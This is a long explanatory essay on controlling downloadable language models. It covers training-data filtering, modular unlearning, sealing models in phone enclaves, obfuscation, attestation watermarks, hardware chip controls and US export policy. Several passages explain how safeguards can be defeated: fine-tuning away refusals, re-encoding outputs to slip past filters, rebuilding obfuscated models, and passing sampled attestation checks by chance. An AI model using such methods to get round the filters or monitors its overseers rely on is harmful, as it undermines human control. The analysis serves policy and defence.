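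They also trained models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM's results stayed close to those of ordinary filtering at every size, and larger models fell further behind their unfiltered counterparts on the removed subject. But the larger models were still better at that subject than the smaller ones, as Roland and colleagues note in their summary of the work.

The developer of a downloadable model would have to delete the module before publishing the weights. If the module were only switched off, anyone who downloaded the model could set m back to 1. Roland and colleagues mention open-weight releases as a possible use, though they designed GRAM mainly for companies that want to offer different abilities to different customers.

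There is less evidence on how well GRAM resists tampering than there is for the models in *Deep Ignorance*. The simulated attacker fine-tuned on about half a million tokens, a 600th of the amount O'Brien and colleagues used. This undid most of the effect of an unlearning method but did not undo GRAM's. Roland and colleagues expect more training to bring back part of the knowledge, as it would with filtered models.

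Their largest model is also less than a fifth the size of the 27-billion-weight model that people were running on laptops by late 2026. They trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes. The 5-billion-weight model gave an unexpected result on the virology it was supposed to keep, which they attribute to its training settings. They don't yet know whether teaching such a model to follow instructions would weaken the separation. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, had not used GRAM in any production model when the results appeared in July 2026.

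### Text that the owner supplies

A model that lacks a fact can still use it if the owner puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on scientific abstracts and asked the models each question with and without its abstract. The models trained on filtered data did well when they had the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

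Filtering therefore works best on information that is hard to find. If a fact is in a library book or on a website, the model's owner can paste in the page or connect the model to a search tool. The model can then explain the page, translate it or combine it with others, because these are general skills that the developer wanted to keep.

A model that lacks knowledge of a subject may still be worse at researching it. Human experts find answers in their own field faster than other people because they know what to search for and can recognise a bad source. Casper and colleagues think the same could be true of language models, but they knew of no direct test on large ones. If so, filtering the training data would impair the model more on tasks that require many connected facts than on questions that a single page can answer.

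### Knowledge that a model can work out

A sufficiently capable model may still prove a mathematical theorem after a developer removes every statement of it from the training text, but it cannot deduce somebody's telephone number once the developer has removed it. Most practical knowledge lies between these two cases, because some of it follows from general principles and some comes only from experiments or experience.

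Casper and colleagues describe evidence that language models can combine scattered pieces of training data into general knowledge that no single document states. It is not known whether this happens with dangerous capabilities in realistic conditions, or how much harmless text it would take. A filter that works on a model with 7 billion weights might therefore fail on a much more capable model, which could work out the missing knowledge from the remaining text. Rathi and Radford's results suggest the opposite, since filtering held larger models back more. But their largest model had 1.8 billion weights, and they measured knowledge of medicine, which depends heavily on facts discovered by observation.

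The owner of a filtered model could also use other models to teach it the missing knowledge, and the developer has no control over this. Even the answers that a safeguarded model gives may help train a second model in harmful capabilities, according to *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026).

### Skills that serve attack and defence

Some capabilities can't be removed without removing something people need. A programmer who fixes a security flaw has to understand how somebody could exploit it. Casper and colleagues list offensive hacking and defensive security as an unsolved case for filtering because the two are so intertwined. GRAM could isolate research papers on cybersecurity in a module, but a model that writes good software has learned from ordinary code much of what an attacker needs. Roland and colleagues accept that a restricted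 capability may be impossible to separate cleanly, by any method, from a wanted one that it overlaps with heavily.

Filtering has also worked poorly against general tendencies, such as producing abusive text. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful material. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of the training documents, while insults require no special knowledge. For example, a model that can write angry dialogue for a play can also write abusive messages.

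Filtering training data suits only outputs that depend on specialised facts that few documents contain, that the owner can't easily look up and that most people don't need. Parts of biology may meet these conditions, but most of computer security doesn't, and neither do defamation, fraud or propaganda.

### Models that people have already downloaded

When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, the company restored the previous version on its servers. It could not have done this with gpt-oss, because every downloaded copy works without its help. Casper and colleagues report that people were downloading the larger gpt-oss model more than 3 million times a month.

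Filtering a new model's training data withholds only what that model would have done better than the models people already have. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. OpenAI treated this as a reason to release the model, because the release would add little danger.

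Tse and colleagues warn that if every developer reasons this way, small increases in risk can add up across releases that each look acceptable. If each new model were 5 per cent more capable than the best one already available, ten releases would raise capability by 63 per cent without any developer taking a large step. They recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative change as well as each model's own contribution.

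They also recommend that, before release, developers test a model in the modified forms its owners are likely to create. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests. Z.AI first gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners and published the weights only after safety evaluations. Any danger discovered after publication will remain in every copy people keep, including copies whose owners never hear of a safer version.

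## Sealing a local model inside protected hardware or scrambled code

A developer who publishes a model's weights loses control of them because anyone who downloads them can read and retrain them. The developer could instead supply a sealed model, which the computer's owner can run but can't read or change. The owner would type a question and get an answer, much as from a company's server, but the model would run on the owner's machine. A filter sealed in with the model could check every answer. The owner couldn't fine-tune away the model's refusals, because fine-tuning requires access to the weights.

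Sealing one model leaves the rest of the computer open, so the owner can still install any other program, including another model. A manufacturer could instead make the computer detect and block every model the manufacturer hasn't approved, but that would make the computer a locked platform. Researchers have built prototypes of both approaches, mainly to protect companies' property rather than to block dangerous text.

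### A whole model in a phone's protected area

Most phone apps that contain a machine-learning model leave it unprotected. Others encrypt the file but, before use, decrypt it into ordinary memory, where anyone who controls the operating system can copy it. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) kept the decrypted model inside TrustZone, a trusted execution environment found in many phones with Arm processors. TrustZone divides the phone into an open side, which runs the usual operating system and apps, and a protected side, which runs its own small operating system. The hardware stops programs on the open side from reading protected memory.

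A question to the model goes through these steps:

1. An app on the open side passes the prompt to the protected side.
2. The protected operating system uses a key held in the hardware to unlock the model's key, which it gives only to the program that runs the model.
3. The open operating system fetches the encrypted weights from storage.
4. The protected program decrypts the weights in protected memory and checks that nobody has altered them.
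5. It calculates the answer and returns the text to the app.

Memory is the main difficulty. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 8 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight, and phones have at most 24 gigabytes for everything. Reserving 8 gigabytes permanently would leave too little for other apps, but loading the model afresh for each question delayed the first word of the answer by 11.6 seconds. The phone spent up to 4.2 of those seconds moving other programs' data, because TrustZone can protect only unbroken blocks of memory.

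Wang and colleagues hid much of this delay by having the phone load and decrypt each layer of the language model while it calculates the one before. This works because the model always runs its layers in the same order. After an answer, the phone also keeps the first few layers in protected memory for the next question if there is room.

The protected side also needed access to the neural processing unit, a chip designed for this kind of arithmetic. Without it, the test device took 164 seconds to read a 512-token prompt, and using the chip made this stage 12.5 times faster. The software that normally controls the chip has about 60,000 lines, and moving it all to the protected side would have made the trusted code much harder to check. Wang and colleagues moved only the roughly 1,000 lines that start each calculation and collect the result. The rest stays on the open side and schedules the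 calculations, and the protected side checks that it hasn't repeated or reordered any. This keeps the addition small, as Anderson's third condition requires, though the trusted code still includes the whole program that runs the model.

The researchers tested four models, with 1.1 to 8 billion weights, on a small circuit board with a phone-type processor and 16 gigabytes of memory. They compared TZ-LLM with an unprotected system that also loaded its weights from storage for each question. On average, across different models and tasks, TZ-LLM took 5.2 to 28.3 per cent longer to produce the first token and wrote the rest 1.3 to 4.9 per cent more slowly. Compared with an unprotected model already in memory, its overhead on the first token reached 8.5 times in the worst case, but was only 13 to 19 per cent for 512-token prompts. Most people would probably accept these delays, so speed is not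 the main obstacle to sealing a small model.

The main obstacle is that the owner has physical possession of the phone. TZ-LLM relies on secure boot to keep the protected software intact, and Wang and colleagues exclude physical attacks because TrustZone doesn't encrypt memory. They expect future hardware to encrypt memory. Every phone would contain the same weights, so one expert who extracted them could publish them for everyone.

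TZ-LLM protects the model's weights but has no filter. A developer could add one that takes little computation, such as a linear probe like those Anthropic uses on its servers. But it would have the usual weaknesses of a filter on a home computer, including that the owner could make unlimited attempts to get past it and ask the model to re-encode its answers. The owner could also save the sealed model's answers and train an ordinary model on them.

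### Letting an open processor do the arithmetic

Many trusted execution environments (enclaves) can't use a fast processor or hold a large model, so researchers have designed systems that split the work. The enclave disguises the weights and sends them to an ordinary graphics card outside. The card does the heavy multiplication on the disguised numbers, and the enclave corrects the result.

Suppose one layer has four weights, arranged in two columns, 2 and 3 in the left one and 1 and 4 in the right one. The input is the pair (1, 2). The layer multiplies the input by each column and adds, which gives 1 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 8 and 1 × 1 + 2 × 4 = 9. A split system could get the same result like this:

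1. The enclave multiplies the left column by 5 and the right column by 3, then swaps them. The disguised columns are (3, 12) and (10, 15).
2. The graphics card multiplies the input by the disguised columns and gets 1 × 3 + 2 × 12 = 27 and 1 × 10 + 2 × 15 = 40.
3. The enclave swaps the results back and divides by 5 and 3. This gives 40 / 5 = 8 and 27 / 3 = 9.

The saving is large in a real model. For a layer with a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix, the card does about 16.8 million multiplications per token, and the enclave does only 4,096 divisions.

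The enclave could hide the weights much better by adding a different random number to each one. With weights W, random numbers R and input X, the card would return X × (W + R), and the enclave would subtract X × R. But calculating X × R takes as much work as calculating X × W, so using the card would save the enclave no work. Designers therefore choose disguises with a simple structure, such as reordering columns, rescaling them or altering a small fraction of the weights.

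Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, examined seven published schemes and found that all of them use some combination of four such disguises and share a weakness. Disguises that take little computation to undo leave much of the original structure in place, and an attacker can use that structure to build a close substitute for the protected model. Refreshing the disguise regularly did not prevent this. They counted an attack as successful if the substitute's accuracy came within five percentage points of the original's.

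The attack applies only to sealed models that the developer fine-tuned from a public model, and the experiments used models with at most 1.5 billion weights. Still, a substitute doesn't have to be exact, because an owner who wants a forbidden output needs only an unfiltered model that is good enough to produce it.

Zhou and colleagues proposed two more disguises that mix the weights more thoroughly. With these added, the attack did no better on average than one that could only query the model. They tested the new disguises only against their existing attack, not against one redesigned to defeat them, and they don't claim that the disguises are secure in general. They also left out newer graphics processors that have their own protected areas and could do the arithmetic without a disguise.

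### Hiding the filter in the program itself

A developer wouldn't need protected hardware if they could hide how a program works. Suppose the developer writes a program that runs a language model on the owner's prompt, applies a filter to the answer, and prints either the answer or a refusal. If the owner can read this program, they can delete the filter. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it gives the same outputs but nobody can understand how it works. A good enough obfuscator would prevent the owner from separating the model from the filter.

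Software companies have long scrambled their code for similar reasons, and other people have regularly unscrambled it. Cryptographers wanted a method with a mathematical guarantee. The strongest version, virtual black-box obfuscation, requires that nobody can learn more from the scrambled program than they could by giving it inputs and looking at the outputs. In 2001, Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can do this for every program. *Obfuscation* (Vitalik, 2026), part of a series by the co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, explains the core idea, which is that anyone who has a program's code can use it as an input.

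To see how this works, choose two long random numbers, a and b, and write two programs:

- LOCK outputs b if its input is a, and otherwise outputs 0.
- TEST takes another program as its input and runs it on a. It outputs 1 if the result is b, and otherwise outputs 0.

Someone who can only send inputs to LOCK and TEST on a remote server has practically no chance of guessing a, and so practically no chance of telling LOCK from a program that always outputs 0. But someone who has the code of both programs, however badly scrambled, can run TEST on LOCK's code and get 1, whereas running TEST on a program that always outputs 0 gives 0. The code therefore reveals something that the outputs alone would not. The full proof combines LOCK and TEST into a single program.

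The theorem means that no general-purpose tool can guarantee this protection. But programs like LOCK and TEST are contrived, and the theorem doesn't prove that a filtered language model could never have it.

### What the weaker guarantee would give

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker aim, indistinguishability obfuscation, usually shortened to iO. Take two programs, C₀ and C₁, of the same size, that give the same output for every input. One might calculate x + x and the other 2 × x. An obfuscator meets the definition if no practical test can tell which of the two it started from. In symbols, for every efficient test D, the difference

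|Pr[D(iO(C₀)) = 1] − Pr[D(iO(C₁)) = 1]|

is negligible, where Pr stands for probability and D outputs 1 when it guesses that the original was C₁.

An obfuscator with unlimited time could easily meet this definition. As *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) explains, it would go through all circuits of the given size in alphabetical order and output the first one that computes the right function. It would turn the programs for x + x and 2 × x into the same circuit, so no one could tell which one it had started from. The hard part is meeting the definition fast enough to be useful.

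The definition doesn't guarantee that any particular secret stays hidden. If every program for some task reveals a secret, the obfuscated program will too. But according to *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026), Shafi Goldwasser and Guy Rothblum showed in 2007 that an efficient obfuscator of this kind is the best possible. The obfuscated program reveals no more than any other program of similar size that does the same job.

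Under this definition, scrambling the filtered model F would make the filter as good as removing the forbidden knowledge from the weights, if there is a second program, G, of the same size that gives the same output as F for every prompt but contains none of that knowledge. If an owner had a method for extracting the knowledge from the scrambled F, it would fail on the scrambled G. The method could therefore be used to tell the two apart, which the definition rules out.

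Nobody has shown that G exists for a real language model. F decides whether to refuse by writing an answer internally and checking it, and G would have to refuse exactly the same prompts without being able to write those answers. If no such G exists, iO might still hide the knowledge, but its definition doesn't guarantee that it will.

Vitalik points out that people can copy even a perfectly scrambled program. The program therefore can't limit how many attempts its owner makes, because the owner can always start again with a fresh copy.

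### What obfuscation costs

For two decades, researchers proposed constructions of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), and others broke many of them. In 2021, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai published a construction whose security follows from assumptions that cryptographers consider well founded. Schneier's *Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2020) called an earlier version "a pretty amazing theoretical result" that was "not even remotely close to being practical".

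A scrambled program's running time is guaranteed only to grow no faster than some fixed power of the original program's size, and that power can be high. In one early family of constructions, the scrambled program's size grew roughly with the 11th power of the original's, and later work cut this to the fifth power. Even at the fifth power, doubling a program's length makes its scrambled version about 32 times larger. Vitalik (2026), in *Obfuscation (Part II)*, estimates that the most cautious constructions would run for longer than the lifetime of the universe.

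Many earlier constructions of iO start from functional encryption, in which a special key reveals the result of one chosen calculation on encrypted data and nothing else. The scrambled program then has to repeat the encryption procedure for each bit of the input, inside the previous decryption. In *Diamond iO*, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) replace these nested encryptions with multiplications of tables of numbers, which they estimate makes this step at least 2^118 (about 3 × 10^35) times faster. The whole calculation is still infeasible because a different step, the final decryption, takes nearly all the time. The method also depends on a new mathematical assumption that other cryptographers have had little time to attack.

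Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO*, which accompanies a podcast interview with the team behind Diamond iO, reports that working code can take more than six hours to scramble a 4-bit circuit and can produce a 50-gigabyte file. Four bits allow only 16 inputs, so a table of all the answers would fit on one line. The file is about 12 times the size of the language model that fits on an ordinary laptop.

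These figures may even be too favourable. In Suegami (2025), *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop*, one of the researchers said that the software hid a fixed key rather than a whole program, left out a step needed for full iO, and used settings that might have been too optimistic about security. In 2026 the project's roadmap, PSE's *Machina iO*, set a goal of scrambling programs with at least 64 bits of input and listed the work as 10 per cent complete. Sixty-four bits is eight letters of ordinary text, and a language model with 8 billion weights does billions of multiplications for each token.

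Another approach, local mixing, does not base its security on a known hard problem. Vitalik's *Obfuscation (Part III)* (2026) describes rewriting a program as a long sequence of simple reversible operations, adding useless ones, and then repeatedly replacing short stretches with different operations that have the same effect. Reversibility matters because an ordinary AND operation discards information (three of its four possible inputs give 0), whereas a reversible operation can be replaced by many others. In Vitalik's example, a circuit that adds two 2-bit numbers grows from 8 operations to 16 when it is made reversible, before any mixing begins.

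Trust in local mixing would have to come from years of failed attacks, as it did for the hash functions that computers use to fingerprint files. The designers of local mixing hope that AI can do three decades of such testing in a few years. Vitalik calls this a "wild and risky bet", since many earlier attempts to hide keys inside readable programs failed. For now, no method can seal even a very small language model in this way.

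### Admitting only approved models

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttestLLM*, designed a system that lets a device run only the models its manufacturer has approved. It is meant to stop a dishonest reseller from replacing the language model on a new phone, which could damage the manufacturer's reputation.

The manufacturer first puts a hidden mark, or watermark, in each layer of the approved model. It chooses secret test inputs and a secret string of bits, with an average of 20 bits per layer. It then adjusts the weights slightly so that when the layer processes the test inputs, a secret calculation on the result gives those bits. In tests on six models with 1 to 15 billion weights, the adjustments lowered average accuracy by less than 0.2 per cent.

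While the model is running, the device checks it like this:

1. After every 100 tokens, a timer in the enclave starts a check.
2. The enclave picks a few layers at random and receives copies of their weights.
3. It runs these layers on the secret test inputs and compares the resulting bits with the expected ones.
4. If every bit matches, the model continues. A single wrong bit makes the enclave stop the model and reset the device.

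Models without the watermark matched between 56 and 81 per cent of the bits, and none of their layers passed. The checks made the approved models only 8 to 9 per cent slower, because the enclave examines only a few layers at a time and the model itself runs outside it. An earlier method, which ran the model in the enclave piece by piece, added more than 470 per cent to the running time.

Because the enclave checks only a sample, an altered model can pass by luck. If the model has M layers, t of them altered, and each check samples k, the chance of passing r checks is

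P = [C(M − t, k) / C(M, k)]^r

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With 32 layers, 4 sampled and 1 altered, the chance of passing one check is C(31, 4) / C(32, 4) = 31,465 / 35,960 = 0.875. This is also the chance that the altered layer is among the 28 that the enclave doesn't pick. The chance of passing 20 checks is 0.875^20, or about 0.07.

| Layers altered (of 32) | Passes 1 check | Passes 5 checks | Passes 20 checks |
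|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.51 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.00001 |
| All | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Twenty checks cover 2,000 tokens. This protects very well against resellers, because a phone that keeps resetting itself is hard to sell. It protects less well against an owner who wants one short text. A 2,000-character recipe takes about 500 tokens, so a model with one altered layer would finish it about half the time, and the owner could try again after a reset. Even a different model might write 100 tokens before the first check. But ordinary fine-tuning usually changes every layer, and Zhang and colleagues found that every layer failed the check when they retrained a whole model.

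A larger problem is that the enclave has to verify which model is running. Otherwise the owner could submit the approved model for checking while using another one. In AttestLLM, a hypervisor monitors the language model's memory and stops the program if anything there changes. The hypervisor relies on the operating system to identify that memory, and Zhang and colleagues assume that the operating system is trustworthy. That is reasonable if the attacker is a reseller who can't alter the operating system, but the owner of an open computer can replace it.

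The manufacturer would therefore have to lock the operating system and stop the owner from running a model in a program that the operating system doesn't recognise as a language model. As with a filter on all text, this requires an allowlist of programs that excludes interpreters. The watermark reliably identifies the approved model, but it doesn't help the computer detect other models.

### An unsealed model on the same machine

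Sealing one model avoids this problem because the enclave never has to recognise any other program. It could also give developers an alternative to publishing readable weights or keeping a model on their own servers. A hospital could run a sealed model on patients' records without sending them to anyone, and the developer wouldn't have to give the hospital weights that somebody could retrain.

How much sealing a model prevents depends on which other models the owner can get. If a sealed model refuses to write a certain text, but an open-weight model of similar ability will write it after some fine-tuning, the owner can install and use the open-weight model instead, without attacking the enclave. Like filtering training data, sealing withholds only what the sealed model does better than the open-weight models people can already download.

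## Controlling AI chips, downloads and users instead of personal computers

A government that can't control a billion home computers may still be able to control the few companies that supply them. A local language model reaches its owner through a short chain of businesses. Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use to train models, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the most advanced ones. A data centre runs the chips, a developer trains the model, and a hosting site such as Hugging Face distributes the weights. An owner who wants to make something physical with the model's help also needs a supplier of materials.

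Controls on these businesses leave a computer's owner free to run any program on it. Like an enclave, they can restrict him only by withholding something he needs and can't get elsewhere.

### Checking where a chip is

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are features of a chip or its firmware that help enforce rules about who may use the chip and for what. The mildest proposal is to verify a chip's location. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers evade the restrictions by buying chips through companies in other countries. A location check could use the same exchange as remote attestation, in which a server sends the chip a random number and the chip returns it signed with its private key. The server would be at a known place and would also time the reply.

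No signal travels faster than light, so the time t sets a limit on the distance:

distance ≤ (speed of light × t) / 2

The formula divides by 2 because the signal travels both ways. If a server in Singapore gets the chip's reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip can't be there.

An owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows. A slow reply could mean that the chip is in China or just that it's behind a congested network. A smuggler could fake a fast reply only by extracting the chip's private key and putting it in a machine near the server. The TEE.fail attack extracted a similar key from Intel's hardware, but if every chip has its own key, the smuggler has to repeat the work for each chip.

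The server gets no information about what the chip is calculating. A location check can therefore help keep chips away from a forbidden buyer, but it can't stop a chip from producing a particular output.

### Expiring licences, limits on linking and FlexHEG

An expiring licence is stricter. It lets the chip run at full speed for a fixed number of days or calculations, after which the firmware slows or stops the chip until the owner installs a new signed licence. A regulator wouldn't need to find a smuggled chip, because it would slow down or stop when its licence expired. The owner could load the licence from a file, so the chip wouldn't need an internet connection. But anyone who could reset the counter or replace the firmware could keep the chip running, and anyone who stole the signing key could license every chip.

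Another proposal is to give each chip fast connections to a fixed group of other chips and only slow connections to the rest. Developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. If the chips have to exchange 200 gigabytes after each training step, this takes half a second at 400 gigabytes per second but 200 seconds at 1 gigabyte per second, which would make ordinary training too slow to be practical.

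However, a limit that regulators set for one training method may not work for the next. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which groups of chips exchange results only once every 500 steps or so. In the example above, that would reduce the average delay to 0.4 seconds per step. The experiments used small models, though, and infrequent exchanges can make training less efficient.

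FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) is a more ambitious design that James Petrie and colleagues described in 2025. It puts an AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second processor, which monitors the chip and can block work that breaks a rule. For example, the second processor could count the calculations in a training run and stop the run at an agreed limit. If someone opens the enclosure, the device can erase the keys the chip needs. The rules can change after the chip is sold, and the designers suggest that several parties, such as rival governments, would have to approve each change.

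FlexHEG is in effect an attempt to satisfy Anderson's conditions for a reference monitor on a chip in someone else's possession. It is more likely to work in a data centre than at home, because inspectors can visit a data centre and an enclosure costing hundreds of dollars adds little to the price of a chip that sells for tens of thousands. But the owner might be a government, which could try to break the enclosure in its own laboratories. A rule about content would also face all the difficulties of recognising forbidden text described earlier, so counting calculations is a much more realistic use.

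These mechanisms are meant to stop companies and governments from training or serving large models. None of them would stop someone from running a downloaded model on a laptop, and they could affect that person only by changing which models become available later.

### Nvidia's objection to kill switches

In July 2025, Chinese officials summoned Nvidia to explain whether one of its chips contained a backdoor, a hidden way for outsiders to access it. A few days later, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches and should not have any. He argued that a built-in way to disable a chip without the user's consent creates a single point of failure that hackers and hostile governments could exploit.

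Reber's example was the Clipper chip, which the US government proposed in 1993 for encrypting telephone calls. The government would have kept a copy of each chip's key so that it could listen to calls when it had legal authority. In 1994, the researcher Matt Blaze found a way to use the chip's encryption while blocking the government's access. Reber also rejected a comparison with the remote locating and wiping of phones, because the phone's owner controls those features.

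This is a good argument against expiring licences. If hospitals and banks depend on chips that stop without a fresh signature, a stolen key, a technical fault or a political dispute could shut them down. The argument is weaker against location checks, because a server that only measures a reply can't turn anything off. Nvidia had also shipped its own restriction, the mining limiter, though that gave nobody a remote switch and the company announced it before the cards went on sale.

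Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, since foreign customers may avoid chips that the US government can disable. In December 2025 the company announced optional software that lets data-centre operators monitor their chips, including their location, and repeated that the chips contained no kill switches.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Chip Security Act would require exporters of advanced AI chips to use some method of detecting smuggling. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee later approved it by 42 votes to 0, according to the legislative news site Legis1. By July 2026, Senate leaders planned to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article on the website of Sen. Banks' office.

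A later version of the bill covers fewer chips. The original text, Office of Rep. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), defined covered chips by their export classification, which since 2023 has included the fastest gaming cards as well as data-centre chips. A June 2026 version, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), excludes chips that are neither designed nor marketed for AI data centres, as well as all chips inside the United States.

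Under the June version, the Commerce Department would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exports. This could be a location check like those described above, a periodic inspection, or a statement from a reliable American company that all its chips are accounted for. The version explicitly does not direct the department to require a kill switch, a mechanism that confines a chip to one area, or physical changes to the hardware. The department could make companies report chips whose location they fail to confirm, and keep a register of where exported chips are and who uses them.

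In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

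The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, argues that location checks would let the United States export more chips, because officials could approve sales they would otherwise refuse for fear of smuggling. Other supporters think the bill is too weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that an owner who expects a periodic inspection can prepare for it, whereas nuclear inspectors also make visits at short notice. Rehman, who has no legal training, calculates from the March committee text that stronger mechanisms might not be required until about four years after the bill becomes law.

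On 8 December 2026, a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill, with a vote possible within days. Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026) reports that the bill includes new requirements that businesses track their chips. A former White House official told them that it would also ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) attributes the lawmakers' support partly to criticism from both parties over whether Nvidia's leadership had complied with export controls.

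### Renting chips in another country

A company that can't import chips can rent them in a data centre abroad. Its staff send their data and programs to the data centre, which trains the model and sends back the weights. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule to close this route (BIS, 2026).

The rule took effect on 19 November. Data centres now need a licence to use controlled chips if they provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The department also required licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of smuggling, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

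Data centres are easier to supervise than home computers because they are large, use a lot of electricity and have paying customers. An operator can check who its customers are and how many chips each one rents. A customer can still hide behind another company, but training a leading model takes thousands of chips for weeks or months, which is hard to split among many small accounts. But someone who rents a single chip for an hour to fine-tune a downloaded model looks like any other small customer.

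### What already runs on home computers

Chip controls are most effective for tasks that need a data centre, such as training a leading model. Running a finished model takes far less hardware. A gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory can hold up to 64 billion weights at 4 bits each, or somewhat fewer because the conversation also uses memory. The 27-billion-weight model that people were running on laptops in late 2026 fits easily. Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model from 2025, has about a trillion weights, which take up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each and would fill 16 such cards.

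In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best models that could run on a single top-end gaming card, then costing around $2,500, matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI warned that the true gap could be longer, because developers may tune small models to do well on tests. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, compares open-weight models of any size with closed models and puts the shortfall in performance at about 15 per cent.

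If the lag of 6 to 12 months still holds, a dangerous ability that first appears in a company's hosted model in January could reach owners of gaming cards between July and the following January. The company's filters would protect the public only until then, unless developers of open-weight models left the relevant knowledge out of their training data. The delay could still be useful, for example as time to repair software flaws that the hosted model finds.

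Restricting chips could lengthen the lag by slowing down the developers who publish weights, but it would not affect models that people already have. Limiting the memory or speed of gaming cards would also hinder games, film editing and scientific work.

### The July 2026 dispute over Chinese models

Many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies. In July 2026, some US officials suggested that they were about to restrict these models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* describes the plan as retaliation for the alleged distillation of American companies' closed models. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one.

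On 24 July, a large group of companies, including Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI, replied with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that open weights let businesses and universities use advanced models without depending on one supplier, and that competition keeps prices down. They also argued that openness helps security, because defenders need models of similar ability if attackers have advanced AI, and because more people can look for flaws in a model they can inspect. On distillation, the companies asked for legal measures targeted at unlawful copying, since developers also use the technique for ordinary purposes.

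Anthropic, which keeps its own leading models closed, did not sign, and some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. In Anthropic's reply, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models and considered harmless ones a public good. A ban on their use by American businesses would not stop dangerous people, he argued, because those people are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposed three other measures:

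- The United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment for making them, and should stop smuggling.
- It should act against industrial-scale distillation, which lets developers build better models than their supply of chips would otherwise allow.
- Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should go through compulsory safety tests before release.

The two sides agreed on more than the accusations suggested, including targeted action on distillation. They mainly disagreed about whether wide access to powerful models helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei said it might not in biology, because a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. The companies cited computer security, where a defender who finds a flaw can send the repair to millions of machines within hours. Both could be right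 about their own example, which is a reason to test models subject by subject instead of treating openness as safe or dangerous in general.

Both sides also had money at stake. Nvidia sells more chips if more organisations run their own models, and Anthropic sells access to models that compete with free ones.

### Whether an imperfect ban would help

The companies concede in their letter that developers cannot control weights after releasing them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. Amodei makes the same point.

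In 2023, Meta released its language model LLaMA only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week after the announcement, somebody posted the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people kept sharing them.

A ban that people can evade may still reduce harm, because most people download models from a few well-known sites. Suppose 1,000 people would use a model to try to cause harm, and removing the model from those sites makes 900 of them give up. If the harm adds up person by person, as with abusive images or petty fraud, and those 900 would have caused as much harm on average as the other 100, the ban prevents about 90 per cent of it.

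Who gives up matters more if one success would be a disaster. If each of the 1,000 people has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. If 900 of them give up, it falls to about 10 per cent. But those who give up are mostly casual owners, who had the least chance of success. If only the determined 100 could ever have succeeded, the ban hardly changes the risk.

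Bans also burden lawful users, who are more likely to obey them. *The Crypto Wars Are Back*, a blog post from the software security company Corgea, compares controls on models with the US restrictions on exporting encryption in the 1990s, which it says bound only the people who least needed stopping. Those restrictions eventually collapsed. In 1995, the publisher of the encryption program PGP printed its code as a book, and people abroad scanned the pages. A modern model's weights would fill far too many pages to print, but the file fits on a laptop disk.

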